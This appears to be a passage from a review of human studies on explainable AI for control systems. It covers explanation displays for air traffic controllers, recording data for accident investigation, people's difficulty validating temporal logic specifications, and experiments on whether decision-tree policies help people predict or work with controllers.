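Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested whether a visual explanation helps air traffic controllers work with automated advice. The 21 participants were 10 students near the end of their training and 11 experts, mostly instructors, who averaged 15 years of operational experience. A genetic algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft in conflict. It compared candidate routes by how long any conflict would last, how long the routes were and how many turns they required.

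The plain display showed only the proposed routes and the instructions for carrying them out. The heat map also showed many of the alternatives the algorithm explored. Green areas marked route changes that kept aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red areas marked those that did not. An air traffic controller could therefore see why an aircraft should turn right rather than left, which is the kind of contrast Miller found people usually want explained.

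Each participant used both displays, in varied order, completing a warm-up scenario and then a measured one with each. The researchers estimated workload from the ratio of theta brain waves at the front of the head to alpha waves at the back. They also derived a measure of acceptance from the difference in alpha waves between the left and right front of the head, and gave participants questionnaires.

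| Measure | Effect of the heat map | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Workload from brain activity | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher | 0.048 |
| Acceptance from brain activity | No significant difference | 0.070 |
| Expected effect on own work performance | No significant difference | 0.620 |

These results are weak evidence for the heat map. Correcting for four tests would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.0125, and neither of the first two results would pass. The reported figures also imply that the display accounted for about 22% of the variation in measured workload within individuals, but only 1.6% of all variation, because people differed so much from one another.

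The interviews complicate the result on willingness, because students generally preferred the heat map but experts ultimately favoured the plain display. The experts worried that the map would clutter the screen and hide critical information. The questionnaires showed no significant difference between the two groups in the effect of the heat map, but a study of 21 people could easily miss a difference that exists.

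None of the four measures shows whether controllers made better decisions. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that lower workload could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions, but workload may also fall because a controller has stopped checking the advice. Participants worried about relying too much on the system, losing skills and becoming less vigilant. When the advice differed from their own plan, some of them, especially students, doubted their own solutions.

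Participants considered the heat map more useful for training and planning than for live operations. This fits the idea of latent explainability, since trainees could learn from the map how the algorithm tends to solve conflicts and later work with a simpler display. Cartocci and colleagues also expect tower controllers, who have to act immediately, to need very short explanations, while en-route controllers, who plan further ahead, can use more detail.

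The advice did not come from a learned controller, but engineers could draw a similar map for one by simulating alternative routes. The map would show which routes are safe, but not how the network chose among them. It would help an operator judge whether the network's advice was appropriate, though it would be of little use to an engineer looking for a fault in the network.

### Advice in the controller's own style

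MAHALO, a project in the European air traffic research programme SESAR, used machine learning to generate advice for controllers. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports an experiment that varied how much information the advice included and how closely it matched a controller's own way of working. The experiment involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and the analysis used data from 32 of them.

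The experiment had three stages:

1. Each controller solved 36 conflicts without advice.
2. The researchers used the recorded solutions to prepare personal advice for each controller and group advice based on the controllers' combined solutions. They also used reinforcement learning to produce optimised advice that ignored the controllers' preferences.
3. Four to six weeks later, the controllers responded to advice in 18 runs, covering two scenarios with every combination of advice and display.

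The simplest display showed only the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third added a text explanation that included the intended distance between the two aircraft.

More transparency had no significant overall effect on any of the measures, which included acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they saw more information. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra information helped controllers see where the advice differed from their own preference. The optimised advice in Sweden aimed for a separation of more than ten miles, over twice the minimum, and many controllers preferred less.

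The researchers then compared controllers whose usual separation was close to that of the optimised advice with those whose usual separation was further from it. In one Italian scenario with the most detailed display, the median controller in the first group left the separation unchanged, while the median in the second changed it by 2.57 miles. The corresponding changes in one Swedish scenario were 1.05 and 3.24 miles. These comparisons need some caution because testing seven measures in four scenarios with three displays makes 84 tests, of which about four would be significant by chance. The researchers report 11 significant results, one of them in the opposite direction.

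Personal advice had mixed effects. Controllers in both Swedish scenarios agreed with it more than with one of the alternatives, but in one Italian scenario they agreed most with the optimised advice. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but the experiment is a weak test of that conclusion. They had too little data to train stable personal models, so they built the personal advice from patterns in six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had not solved the same conflict consistently.

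Advice can also add work. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* explains that a controller who would otherwise only have to find a solution must also read the advice and compare it with their own plan. The MAHALO controllers were open to using the system but less keen to base decisions on its output without inspecting it first, according to CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*.

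### Accepting advice is not the same as deciding well

MAHALO's researchers had expected transparency to increase acceptance, but they came to think it should increase acceptance of good advice and reduce acceptance of bad advice. An average acceptance rate cannot show whether it does both.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. The figures below are invented to show how three displays might compare:

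| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 765 | 50 | 815 |
| Persuasive explanation | 855 | 90 | 945 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 792 | 10 | 802 |

The persuasive explanation produces the highest acceptance rate but also the most accepted mistakes. This is over-reliance, where people follow advice they should have rejected. The explanation that exposes errors has the lowest acceptance rate, but it prevents 40 of the 50 mistakes that users would have accepted without an explanation. To tell the two kinds of explanation apart, experimenters have to include advice they know is bad and count how often people accept it.

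Deciding which advice is bad can be difficult. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* labels four combinations of conformance and transparency. Advice that matches the air traffic controller's approach and that the controller understands is "Perfect AI", while understandable advice that differs from that approach is "Peculiar AI". The scheme treats matching advice as "the right thing", but the controller's habit may be wrong. For example, ten miles of separation may be needlessly cautious or, in bad weather, wise, and a rating of agreement doesn't show which.

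*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying how controllers judge advice. Controllers thought aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic. Neither agent was learned. Hawk follows rules and decides on one instruction at a time, while Falcon optimises complete plans for several aircraft together. The display highlighted the other aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision, and it also showed Falcon's plans.

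The highlighted aircraft helped controllers find faults. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the controllers pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They could see that Hawk was too cautious and why. In another case, Hawk kept directing an aircraft that a competent controller would have allowed to resume its own navigation, and the controllers could not work out why. Falcon's plans contained more information but were harder to interpret.

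Understanding an agent did not guarantee that controllers would trust it. One controller described growing more negative towards an agent after seeing it repeatedly fail to act early. An agent could be transparent and safe and still fall short of the controllers' professional standards. These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were watching the traffic rather than handling it, so the findings do not show whether people could find the same faults in time to intervene.

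### Rebuilding the sequence of events

Accident investigators depend on data that someone arranged to record beforehand. Under EXP-09, the applicant must provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the operation, how the system behaved and interacted with the user.

EASA distinguishes three uses for such data. Airlines and other organisations monitor whether they are using the system safely. Applicants check whether the system still performs as expected, for instance whether its inputs have drifted from the conditions assumed in training. Official investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents to prevent others, and do not try to establish which individuals were responsible.

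Investigators need a recording that lets them reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs and identify unexpected behaviour. It should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue until the system stops. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power. Investigators also need the tools and documentation to convert the data into a readable form.

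A simple example shows why the sequence can matter more than a readable model. Suppose a system recommends a rate of descent to a pilot using the formula

r = h × v / d,

where h is the height above the runway, v the speed over the ground and d the measured distance to the runway. The aircraft flies at two nautical miles per minute and the pilot follows every recommendation. The distance sensor freezes at ten miles and recovers four minutes later:

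| Time | True distance | Measured distance | Height | Recommended descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 10 miles | 10 miles | 3,000 feet | 600 feet per minute |
| 2 minutes | 6 miles | 10 miles | 2,010 feet | 400 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes, just before recovery | 2 miles | 10 miles | 1,350 feet | 270 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes, just after recovery | 2 miles | 2 miles | 1,350 feet | 1,350 feet per minute |

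At the end, the system recommends a descent more than twice as steep as at the start. The formula is very easy to read and correctly explains the recommendation in terms of the aircraft's height and distance, but it doesn't show why the aircraft was so high. An investigator can find that out by comparing the recorded distances with the aircraft's true position, for example from radar data.

If a neural network had made the recommendations, the investigator could use the same records without first finding a readable version of it. A surrogate might even mislead, because accidents often happen in unusual states, where it may not match the network. With the recorded inputs and an exact copy of the network, the investigator can:

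1. Run the network on the recorded inputs and check that it gives the recorded outputs. If it doesn't, the installed software or hardware may have been at fault.
2. Compare the inputs with independent evidence of what was really happening, to find sensor faults.
3. Correct the faulty input in a simulation of the whole flight and see whether the accident still happens, as in the causal tests described earlier.

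The first step requires a complete record. If a controller issues 50 commands a second and the recorder saves one set of inputs a second, 49 of every 50 sets are missing. If the network has memory, the record must also include its earlier inputs or its internal state at the start of the recording. If it makes random choices, the record must include those too. Investigators must also know which version of the network was running.

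A controller that works in named steps can produce more informative records. The timeline in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* includes how the agent classified each conflict and which strategy it selected from a ranked list. A typical neural network has no such steps to record, so an investigator has to test it with changed inputs to learn why it responded as it did.

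What the operator saw and did matters just as much. In the example, investigators would want to know whether the display warned the pilot that the distance reading had frozen, and what reason it gave for the steep descent. EASA expects the recording to help identify when communication or cooperation between the user and the system deteriorated, which may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. These can show what the pilot could have seen and what the pilot did next, but not whether the pilot read or believed the explanation.

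## Can people check a controller from a specification in temporal logic?

An accident investigator has to explain one recorded run, but before a controller enters service, someone has to judge all the runs it might produce. Some researchers propose that people could do this by reading a specification in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The main evidence comes from two experiments with simple robot games, in which people did poorly.

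### A formula for the cart

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a temporal logic for measured quantities. Its smallest statements compare a signal with a number, for example |θ| < 12° for the angle of the pole. Engineers combine these statements using "and", "or", "not" and three temporal operators:

- G_[a,b] φ ("globally", or always) means that φ holds at every moment from a to b.
- F_[a,b] φ ("finally", or eventually) means that φ holds at some moment from a to b.
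- φ U_[a,b] ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some moment from a to b, and φ holds at every moment before that.

A specification for the cart and pole might be

G_[0,20](|x| < 2.4 and |θ| < 12°) and F_[0,20](|x| < 0.1).

In English, the cart always stays within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical for 20 seconds, and at some moment during that time the cart is within 0.1 units of the centre.

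Researchers understandably call such formulas interpretable. The formula fits on one line and translates directly into English, and each number in it is a limit or a time that an engineer can recognise, unlike the weights of a neural network.

But the formula requires less than a reader might think. A cart that starts at the centre satisfies the second part immediately, and may then spend the rest of the run near the end of the track. If the engineer wants the cart to settle at the centre, the second part should be

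F_[0,15] G_[0,5](|x| < 0.1),

which means that at some moment in the first 15 seconds, a five-second period begins in which the cart stays near the centre. Here the inner times count from that moment, not from the start of the run.

A computer can also calculate the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. For the limit on the pole, the margin is the smallest value of 12° − |θ| during the run. If the pole's largest lean is 9 degrees, the margin is 3 degrees. If its largest lean is 14 degrees, the margin is −2 degrees and the run violates the formula.

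### A claim that nobody had tested

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence that people can use such formulas. They searched a database of scientific papers from 2012 to 2022 for "temporal logic" together with words such as "interpretable" and "explainable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of those cited social science research that supported their approach, but none built its findings into their algorithms. None of the 25 papers had anyone other than the authors try to interpret the formulas.

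One search of one database may have missed some tests, and an untested claim can still be true. But some formulas in this literature are much harder to read than the one for the cart. One that Siu and colleagues call simple depends on whether a signal z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491. If it does, a velocity must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490. If it doesn't, a signal y must fall below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491. Anyone can check these comparisons against a recording, but the behaviour they describe is much less clear.

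### Judging every plan at once

Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment on validation, which is deciding whether a specification captures what people want, as opposed to verification, which is checking whether a system meets the specification. The 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. After a short introduction with practice questions, each participant judged 30 specifications for the blue team in a grid-based game of capture the flag. Blue had to get a flag and bring it home without being caught by red players, who never moved and were absent from some games.

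The participants chose one of three answers: the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win; it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it; or it was invalid because it allowed plans that would lose.

A simpler game shows what this involves. A robot starts in column 1, row 1, and must reach a flag in column 7, row 1. An opponent stands in column 4, row 3, and catches the robot if it comes within one square. The specification is

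G_[0,30](row ≤ 2) and F_[0,30](column = 7 and row = 1).

If the robot drives straight along row 1, it wins. But the specification also lets it use row 2, where it would pass next to the opponent and be caught, so the specification is invalid. Changing the first limit to row ≤ 1 would make it valid. Adding the requirement that the column is always at most 5 would make the specification impossible to satisfy.

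The participants saw the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, indented English text with each condition on its own line, and a decision tree. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On average, picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, and answering "valid" every time would score 50%, because half the specifications were valid. With 62 participants, the 45% average is clearly above 33% but not clearly below 50%.

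The format made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the text. Since the text replaced every symbol with English words, unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. The specifications' length and nesting depth had no significant effect either, but all the specifications were short compared with what a real robot needs.

Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly. Its rank correlation with score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in ranks. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An engineer therefore could not tell which judgements were reliable by asking people how sure they were.

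### The tendency to approve

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more than half the time, but those that allowed blue to lose less than half the time. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to approve specifications an affirmation bias. An average score can hide how serious the problem is. Someone who ignored the specifications, answered "valid" 60% of the time and divided the other answers equally between the two kinds of "invalid" would, on average, get 60% of the valid specifications right but only 20% of the invalid ones. If half the specifications were valid, the total would be 40%. For a safety check, the 80% of invalid specifications that this person would approve or misdiagnose matter most.

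One possible reason is that people stop once they find a plan that wins. In the robot example, most people would first think of the straight path along row 1, which wins. But a specification is valid only if every possible path wins, so a single losing path proves it invalid.

Earlier work partly supports this interpretation. Siu and colleagues report that Vinter found similar biases in computer scientists who read specifications in Z, another formal language. Years of experience predicted these readers' accuracy better than their type of training. They also tended to replace logic with everyday reasoning when a specification referred to familiar things. This is a reason to be careful with English translations, because familiar words may encourage people to rely on what usually happens instead of what the specification permits.

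### Does it help to draw the robot's path?

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better if they have to produce examples. Siu also worked on it, so it is a follow-up from the same laboratory, not an independent replication. The 55 participants played a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so random guessing would score 50% on average.

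A control group judged the specifications without drawing anything on the screen. Two other groups had to draw three permitted paths that won before answering "valid", or one permitted path that lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked whether each path satisfied the specification and rejected it if it did not. The results below leave out four people who thought aloud during the task and eight who gave up:

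| Group | People | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback from software | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

Each group did better than guessing, but the groups did not differ significantly. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. For drawing with feedback, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16. The exclusions may also have favoured the control group, which lost four of its 17 members, while the group with feedback lost one of 16.

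The drawings show that people can understand the constraints and still reach the wrong conclusion. When a specification was valid, people who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. When it was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have done so. In the earlier example, someone could draw three permitted paths along row 1 that differ only in where the robot pauses. The robot wins on all three, but none reveals the danger in row 2.

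One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If such a robot could not lose, the specification was safe. This approach turns the task into a search for counterexamples. Hurley and colleagues did not test whether teaching it to people would improve their accuracy.

In the follow-up, whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy, so the earlier affirmation bias did not clearly reappear. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect either, but only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5. The overall average of 65% cannot be compared directly with the earlier 45%, because participants chose between two answers instead of three.

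### How people misread "always", "eventually" and "until"

Research on linear temporal logic (LTL), an older logic related to STL, shows more clearly what people get wrong. LTL describes a sequence of steps using statements that are either true or false, such as "the valve is open", instead of signals measured in seconds and degrees. It uses G, F and U without time limits and adds X, which means "at the next step".

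Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, used answers from 90 students to develop a set of questions, and then tested these on two more groups of students and 29 researchers who had some experience with LTL. A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested other groups, including researchers at a symposium on a version of LTL for runs that end. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both directions of translation:

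| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students | 24% | 47% |
| 31 embedded systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 embedded systems students, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |
| 24 respondents from the symposium and their colleagues | 20% | 34% |

The groups answered different questions, so only the comparison within each row is reasonably fair. In every group, people made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. Even the symposium group wrote a third of its formulas incorrectly.

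The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Suppose an engineer wants the valve to open at the next step whenever the pressure is too high. The correct formula is

G(high pressure → X valve open).

Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step. If the pressure starts out normal, a controller satisfies the shorter formula even if it never opens the valve.

People misread "until" in two ways. In LTL, "the heater is on until the tank is hot" requires the tank to become hot at some point. About half of the 57 logic students overlooked this when they matched formulas to runs. Other people assume that the heater must then switch off, but the formula still holds if the tank becomes hot and the heater stays on forever. The slides *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrast this second misreading with the correct one.

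Experts also made a subtler mistake with "eventually". Asked to write that a red light is on in exactly one step, four of the researchers' answers were similar to

F(red and X G not red).

But a light that flashes five times before going off for good also satisfies this formula, because "eventually" can refer to the last flash. A correct version is

(not red) U (red and X G not red),

which keeps the light off until its only flash.

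These participants answered abstract questions, mostly without software to show them what their formulas implied. STL uses the same operators, so people probably make similar mistakes with it, although these experiments did not test that. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the first study's data on matching runs to formulas, they found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. The first study's participants judged one run at a time, which is much easier than judging every permitted run. In two of the three rounds, they still had more trouble with runs that violated the formula than with runs that satisfied it.

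### Training and tools

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that the same research group built from its list of mistakes. The tutor creates wrong answers that match known misconceptions, for example by deleting a G from the correct formula. A learner who picks one sees a run that shows why it is wrong. After at least five mistakes, the learner also gets an explanation of the most likely misconception, and later questions focus on it.

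By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. A missing "always" was again the most common problem. These are usage figures with no comparison group, so they don't show whether the tutor improves understanding.

*STL Debugger* generates example signals for an STL formula so that its writer can see what the formula permits. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used the tool to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations, and reports that it was useful both for beginners and for people with a background in logic, including the paper's own authors. This is encouraging, but it does not come from a controlled test.

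Which examples people see probably matters. In the robot game, ten more paths along row 1 would only make a bad specification look better. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people runs that the specification permits by a very small margin, since these may reveal where it differs from what was intended. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is, to counter their tendency to approve. Both ideas seem promising, but by late 2026 nobody seems to have published a trial of them or a replication of either STL experiment.

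Other tools help people write formulas. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), engineers can use structured English or graphical interfaces, have a language model translate their instructions, or learn formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour. These tools may prevent many writing mistakes, but somebody still has to read the formula and decide whether it matches what they meant.

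### How far the results apply

The STL experiments used games on a grid, and the participants had only a short introduction. Few were experts, and all were probably new to the task. An engineer who has worked with the same chemical reactor for years might do much better, because they know which failures to look for. The participants also earned money for right answers but, unlike a certifier, faced no serious consequences for approving something dangerous.

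Hurley and colleagues made the task harder by writing their specifications in terms of absolute positions, such as row and column numbers. They did this because a specification that said "always stay more than two squares from the opponent and eventually reach the goal" would have been trivial to check. This is reasonable for an experiment that needs difficult questions, but an engineer would do better to write the second kind. The results therefore don't show that people fail to understand formulas that state the intention directly.

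A more basic limit is that neither experiment tested whether a formula can help people understand or predict a particular learned controller. The formulas in both experiments constrained a planner, which could choose any path they allowed, and did not describe a neural network. Suppose a network controls the robot in the earlier example and always drives it along row 1. The robot satisfies the specification and never gets caught, but the specification also allows paths on which it would be caught. A person who calls the specification invalid is right, but still doesn't know which path the network will take.

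Within these limits, the results are strong evidence that people can't always validate a specification, even when it is short and has a precise meaning. They don't show that people can never learn to do so. They also don't show that formulas are worse than other forms of explanation, such as a description of the network's behaviour, because neither experiment made that comparison.

### What a computer can still check

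Software can check whether a path satisfies a formula even if people find the formula unintuitive or misunderstand it. In the second experiment, participants in the group with feedback drew 506 paths, and the software rejected the 108 that violated the specification.

A computer can also search all the permitted paths in the robot game. If the robot can wait or move in four directions, 30 steps allow 5^30 sequences of moves, or nearly 10^21. The computer doesn't have to list them, because the limit on rows leaves only 14 squares. It can work out which of these the robot can reach at each step, and whether the robot has already visited the goal. It would quickly find the dangerous path through row 2. For a learned controller, it would instead have to check the closed loop, which is much harder.

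The computer can find the path through row 2 only because someone has specified that coming within one square of the opponent counts as losing. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that a computer could, strictly speaking, verify their task. They used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are harder to put into a formula, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". An engineer can turn part of the validation into verification by writing a second requirement in different terms and having the computer search for a run that satisfies the first but violates the second.

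Recent work on robots makes the same distinction. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner that produces behaviour directly from a specification translated from ordinary language. The planner guarantees correct behaviour only if the translation is right, the system has matched the user's words to the right objects, and its model of the robot's actions is accurate. The user therefore has to check the translation and the matched objects. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a formally valid plan can miss what the user meant by safety, for example when the assumptions about the surroundings are wrong. If an engineer leaves the G out of the valve formula, a computer may correctly prove that the controller satisfies the incorrect formula, but the valve may still stay shut when the pressure rises.

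## Do decision trees, rules and programs help people understand a controller?

A decision tree, rule list or program can describe what a controller actually does, and may even compute its commands in operation. People might therefore learn more from reading one than from reading a temporal logic specification, which describes what the controller should do. Researchers have built many policies in these forms, including 49 of the interpretable policies in the survey by Saulières. Far fewer researchers have given such a policy to other people and measured what those people could do with it.

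Some papers treat the question as settled. Ringer and Tokic, for example, write that studies with people have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. They cite a position paper on classification models and Lipton's essay on the meaning of interpretability, neither of which reports an experiment with controllers.

Four experiments in three papers are more directly relevant. Matthew Gombolay of the Georgia Institute of Technology is an author of all three papers, so the experiments are not independent. Their results still differ widely depending on whether people had to trace a policy by hand, predict what a machine would do, or work alongside it.

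### Tracing a policy by hand

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*) sent an online questionnaire to 15 people. Each participant saw three policies for the cart and pole: a decision tree, a rule list and a small neural network. For each policy, they worked out what the controller would do in five given states, then rated how easy the policy was to interpret and to use as a decision aid.

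The researchers had simplified the network to make the arithmetic manageable, removing its nonlinearities and limiting its weights to two values. Participants still took significantly longer with it than with the tree or the rule list, and they rated the other two significantly higher. The differences in time were very consistent across participants. The test statistic was 26, and its maximum of 30 would have required the times for the three policies to fall in the same order for all 15 people. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it.

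This is good evidence that people can trace a small tree faster than a network, but weak evidence that they understand the tree, because the results cover times and ratings but not whether the answers were right. The readable policies also did not always perform well. The tree earned 499.5 of 500 points on the cart, but on a simulated lunar lander, converting the trained model into a tree with sharp tests reduced its average score from 97.9 to −88, while the network scored 87.7.

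Researchers have continued to use tracing as a test. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, trained trees whose leaves contain short linear formulas, and illustrated their readability with a worked example and a demonstration on 14 small robot cars. An extension, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), added a survey in which 34 people calculated the outputs of a tree, a paragraph with the same rules, and a network. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, had people work out by hand what a policy would do in an Atari game, and rate how much they trusted the original and readable policies based on video clips.

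A computer could do all these tasks faster than a person. Tracing is useful practice for someone who has to check a single command, but nobody needs to calculate a car's steering angle by hand while driving. Predicting behaviour from a moving scene is a more realistic test.

### Predicting what a car will do next

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) compared four ways of presenting one policy for a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The policy was a complete decision tree of depth three, which has seven tests and eight leaves. A person had written it, so this was not a learned controller. The researchers took it from a set of 200 such policies and also presented it as:

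- a paragraph generated from a template
- a simplified version of that text, with indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

Because all four versions contained the same rules, none was more faithful than another, and any difference must have come from the presentation.

The 231 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They first watched a one-minute video of the car, which ended either in a crash or at a finish line. Then they watched four eight-second clips and predicted the car's next few moves, choosing among five answers such as "move right and speed up". Each participant then received one of the four explanations and answered the same four questions again.

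With the tree, people got about 1.3 more questions right out of four than with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than with the paragraph. These are large differences, given that someone guessing among the five answers to each question would get only 0.8 right on average.

The researchers also calculated a score that takes account of confidence:

score = Σ cₐ,ᵢ δₐ,ᵢ − Σ c_b,ᵢ δ_b,ᵢ, summed over the four questions.

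Here δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, c is the person's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and a and b mean after and before the explanation. Someone who goes from a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 to a right one with confidence 0.8 gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points. Compared with the simplified text, the gain was about 2.5 points larger with the tree and about 1.4 points larger with the program.

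The program's advantage is less certain than the tree's, because Tambwekar and Gombolay report a significant advantage over text in the number of right answers only for the tree. People can also gain points by becoming less confident in a wrong answer. Someone who gives the same wrong answer twice, but whose confidence falls from 1 to 0.2, gains 0.8 points. That change has some value, but it doesn't show that the person can predict the car.

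The experiment had no group that answered the questions again without an explanation, so its results can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of seeing the same clips again. This doesn't affect the comparison between formats, because everyone saw the clips twice.

(An earlier version, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, reports on the same 231 people, so it is not a second experiment.)

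### Building a house with a robot

An operator often has to act while reading an explanation. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, using the video game Minecraft. A person and a simulated robot had to work together on a house made from 89 objects. The robot could gather materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build the house.

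The robot's behaviour came from two decision trees, each with four leaves. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used this to choose the robot's next action. The researchers designed both trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot study with 30 people. They compared three displays: no explanation, a short phrase giving the current leaf's result, and the full tree with the active path highlighted.

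In one experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the game stopped and they answered questions about it. The questions covered three levels of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them:

| Level | Example of what people had to know | Short phrase | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the robot is doing now | No significant gain | No significant gain |
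| Comprehension | What the robot considers when it decides | Gain | Gain |
| Projection | What the robot will do next | No significant gain reported | Gain |

As in the driving experiment, the tree helped people predict. Part of the gain is unsurprising, because some questions were about which features the robot took into account, and the tree displays those features.

The other experiment tested whether this knowledge helped people do the job. The 30 participants were between 18 and 23 years old and had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They first built the house alone, and then with the robot under each of the three displays. The researchers told them they would meet three different robots, but all three were programmed the same way. Half the participants saw both of the robot's trees, or the phrases from both, and the others saw only the part that chose its actions.

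The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided the participants into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices". Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with either the full tree or no explanation. The full tree did not help them. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without, and those who saw information from both trees were slower than those who saw it from one.

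Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it only took up their time. That is plausible, but the groups are small, and the researchers divided participants into them after looking at the data. The result for experts is also close to the usual significance threshold (p ≈ 0.04). "Experts" here are people who build quickly in Minecraft, and they may or may not know much about robots or decision trees.

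The task also gave people little opportunity to benefit from explanations. The robot had been designed to cooperate well, so nobody gained anything by noticing a mistake. If the robot had sometimes fetched the wrong material, experts might have saved several minutes of building by spending a few seconds reading the tree.

### Noticing a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) examined whether a readable model helps people notice mistakes. Its experiments concerned prediction, not control. About 3,800 people took part online, and most estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the features' weights, while others saw only the result.

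People who could see a two-feature model of apartment prices were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who could see the model's weights were also less able to correct its large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for an apartment with three bathrooms but only one bedroom.

The researchers suspect that the visible weights gave people too much to take in, so they paid less attention to how odd the apartment was. A process engineer could make the same mistake by carefully checking that a tree has applied its threshold of 7.9 bar, but not whether the pressure reading is plausible. Nobody has shown that this happens with controllers, where an engineer may know the plant far better than these participants knew the housing market. The experiments do show that people who can simulate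 a model may still fail to catch its errors, so one ability can't serve as a measure of the other.

### The studies compared

The table sorts the experiments by what people had to do. A dash means that the comparison of ratings does not apply.

| Study | Audience | Task | Objective result | Subjective rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 15 people | Predict, by tracing a policy | Faster with tree or rules than with a simplified network | Tree and rules rated higher than the network |
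| Tambwekar and Gombolay | 231 online workers | Predict a car's next moves | More correct answers with the tree than with text | Simplified text rated more useful than the tree or program |
| Paleja and colleagues, watching | 48 people | Answer questions about a robot and predict it | Better comprehension and prediction with the tree | – |
| Paleja and colleagues, building | 13 slower players | Use the robot | Faster with a short phrase, no gain from the tree | Robot with the tree rated more intelligent (all players) |
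| Paleja and colleagues, building | 17 faster players | Use the robot | Slower with explanations | The same |
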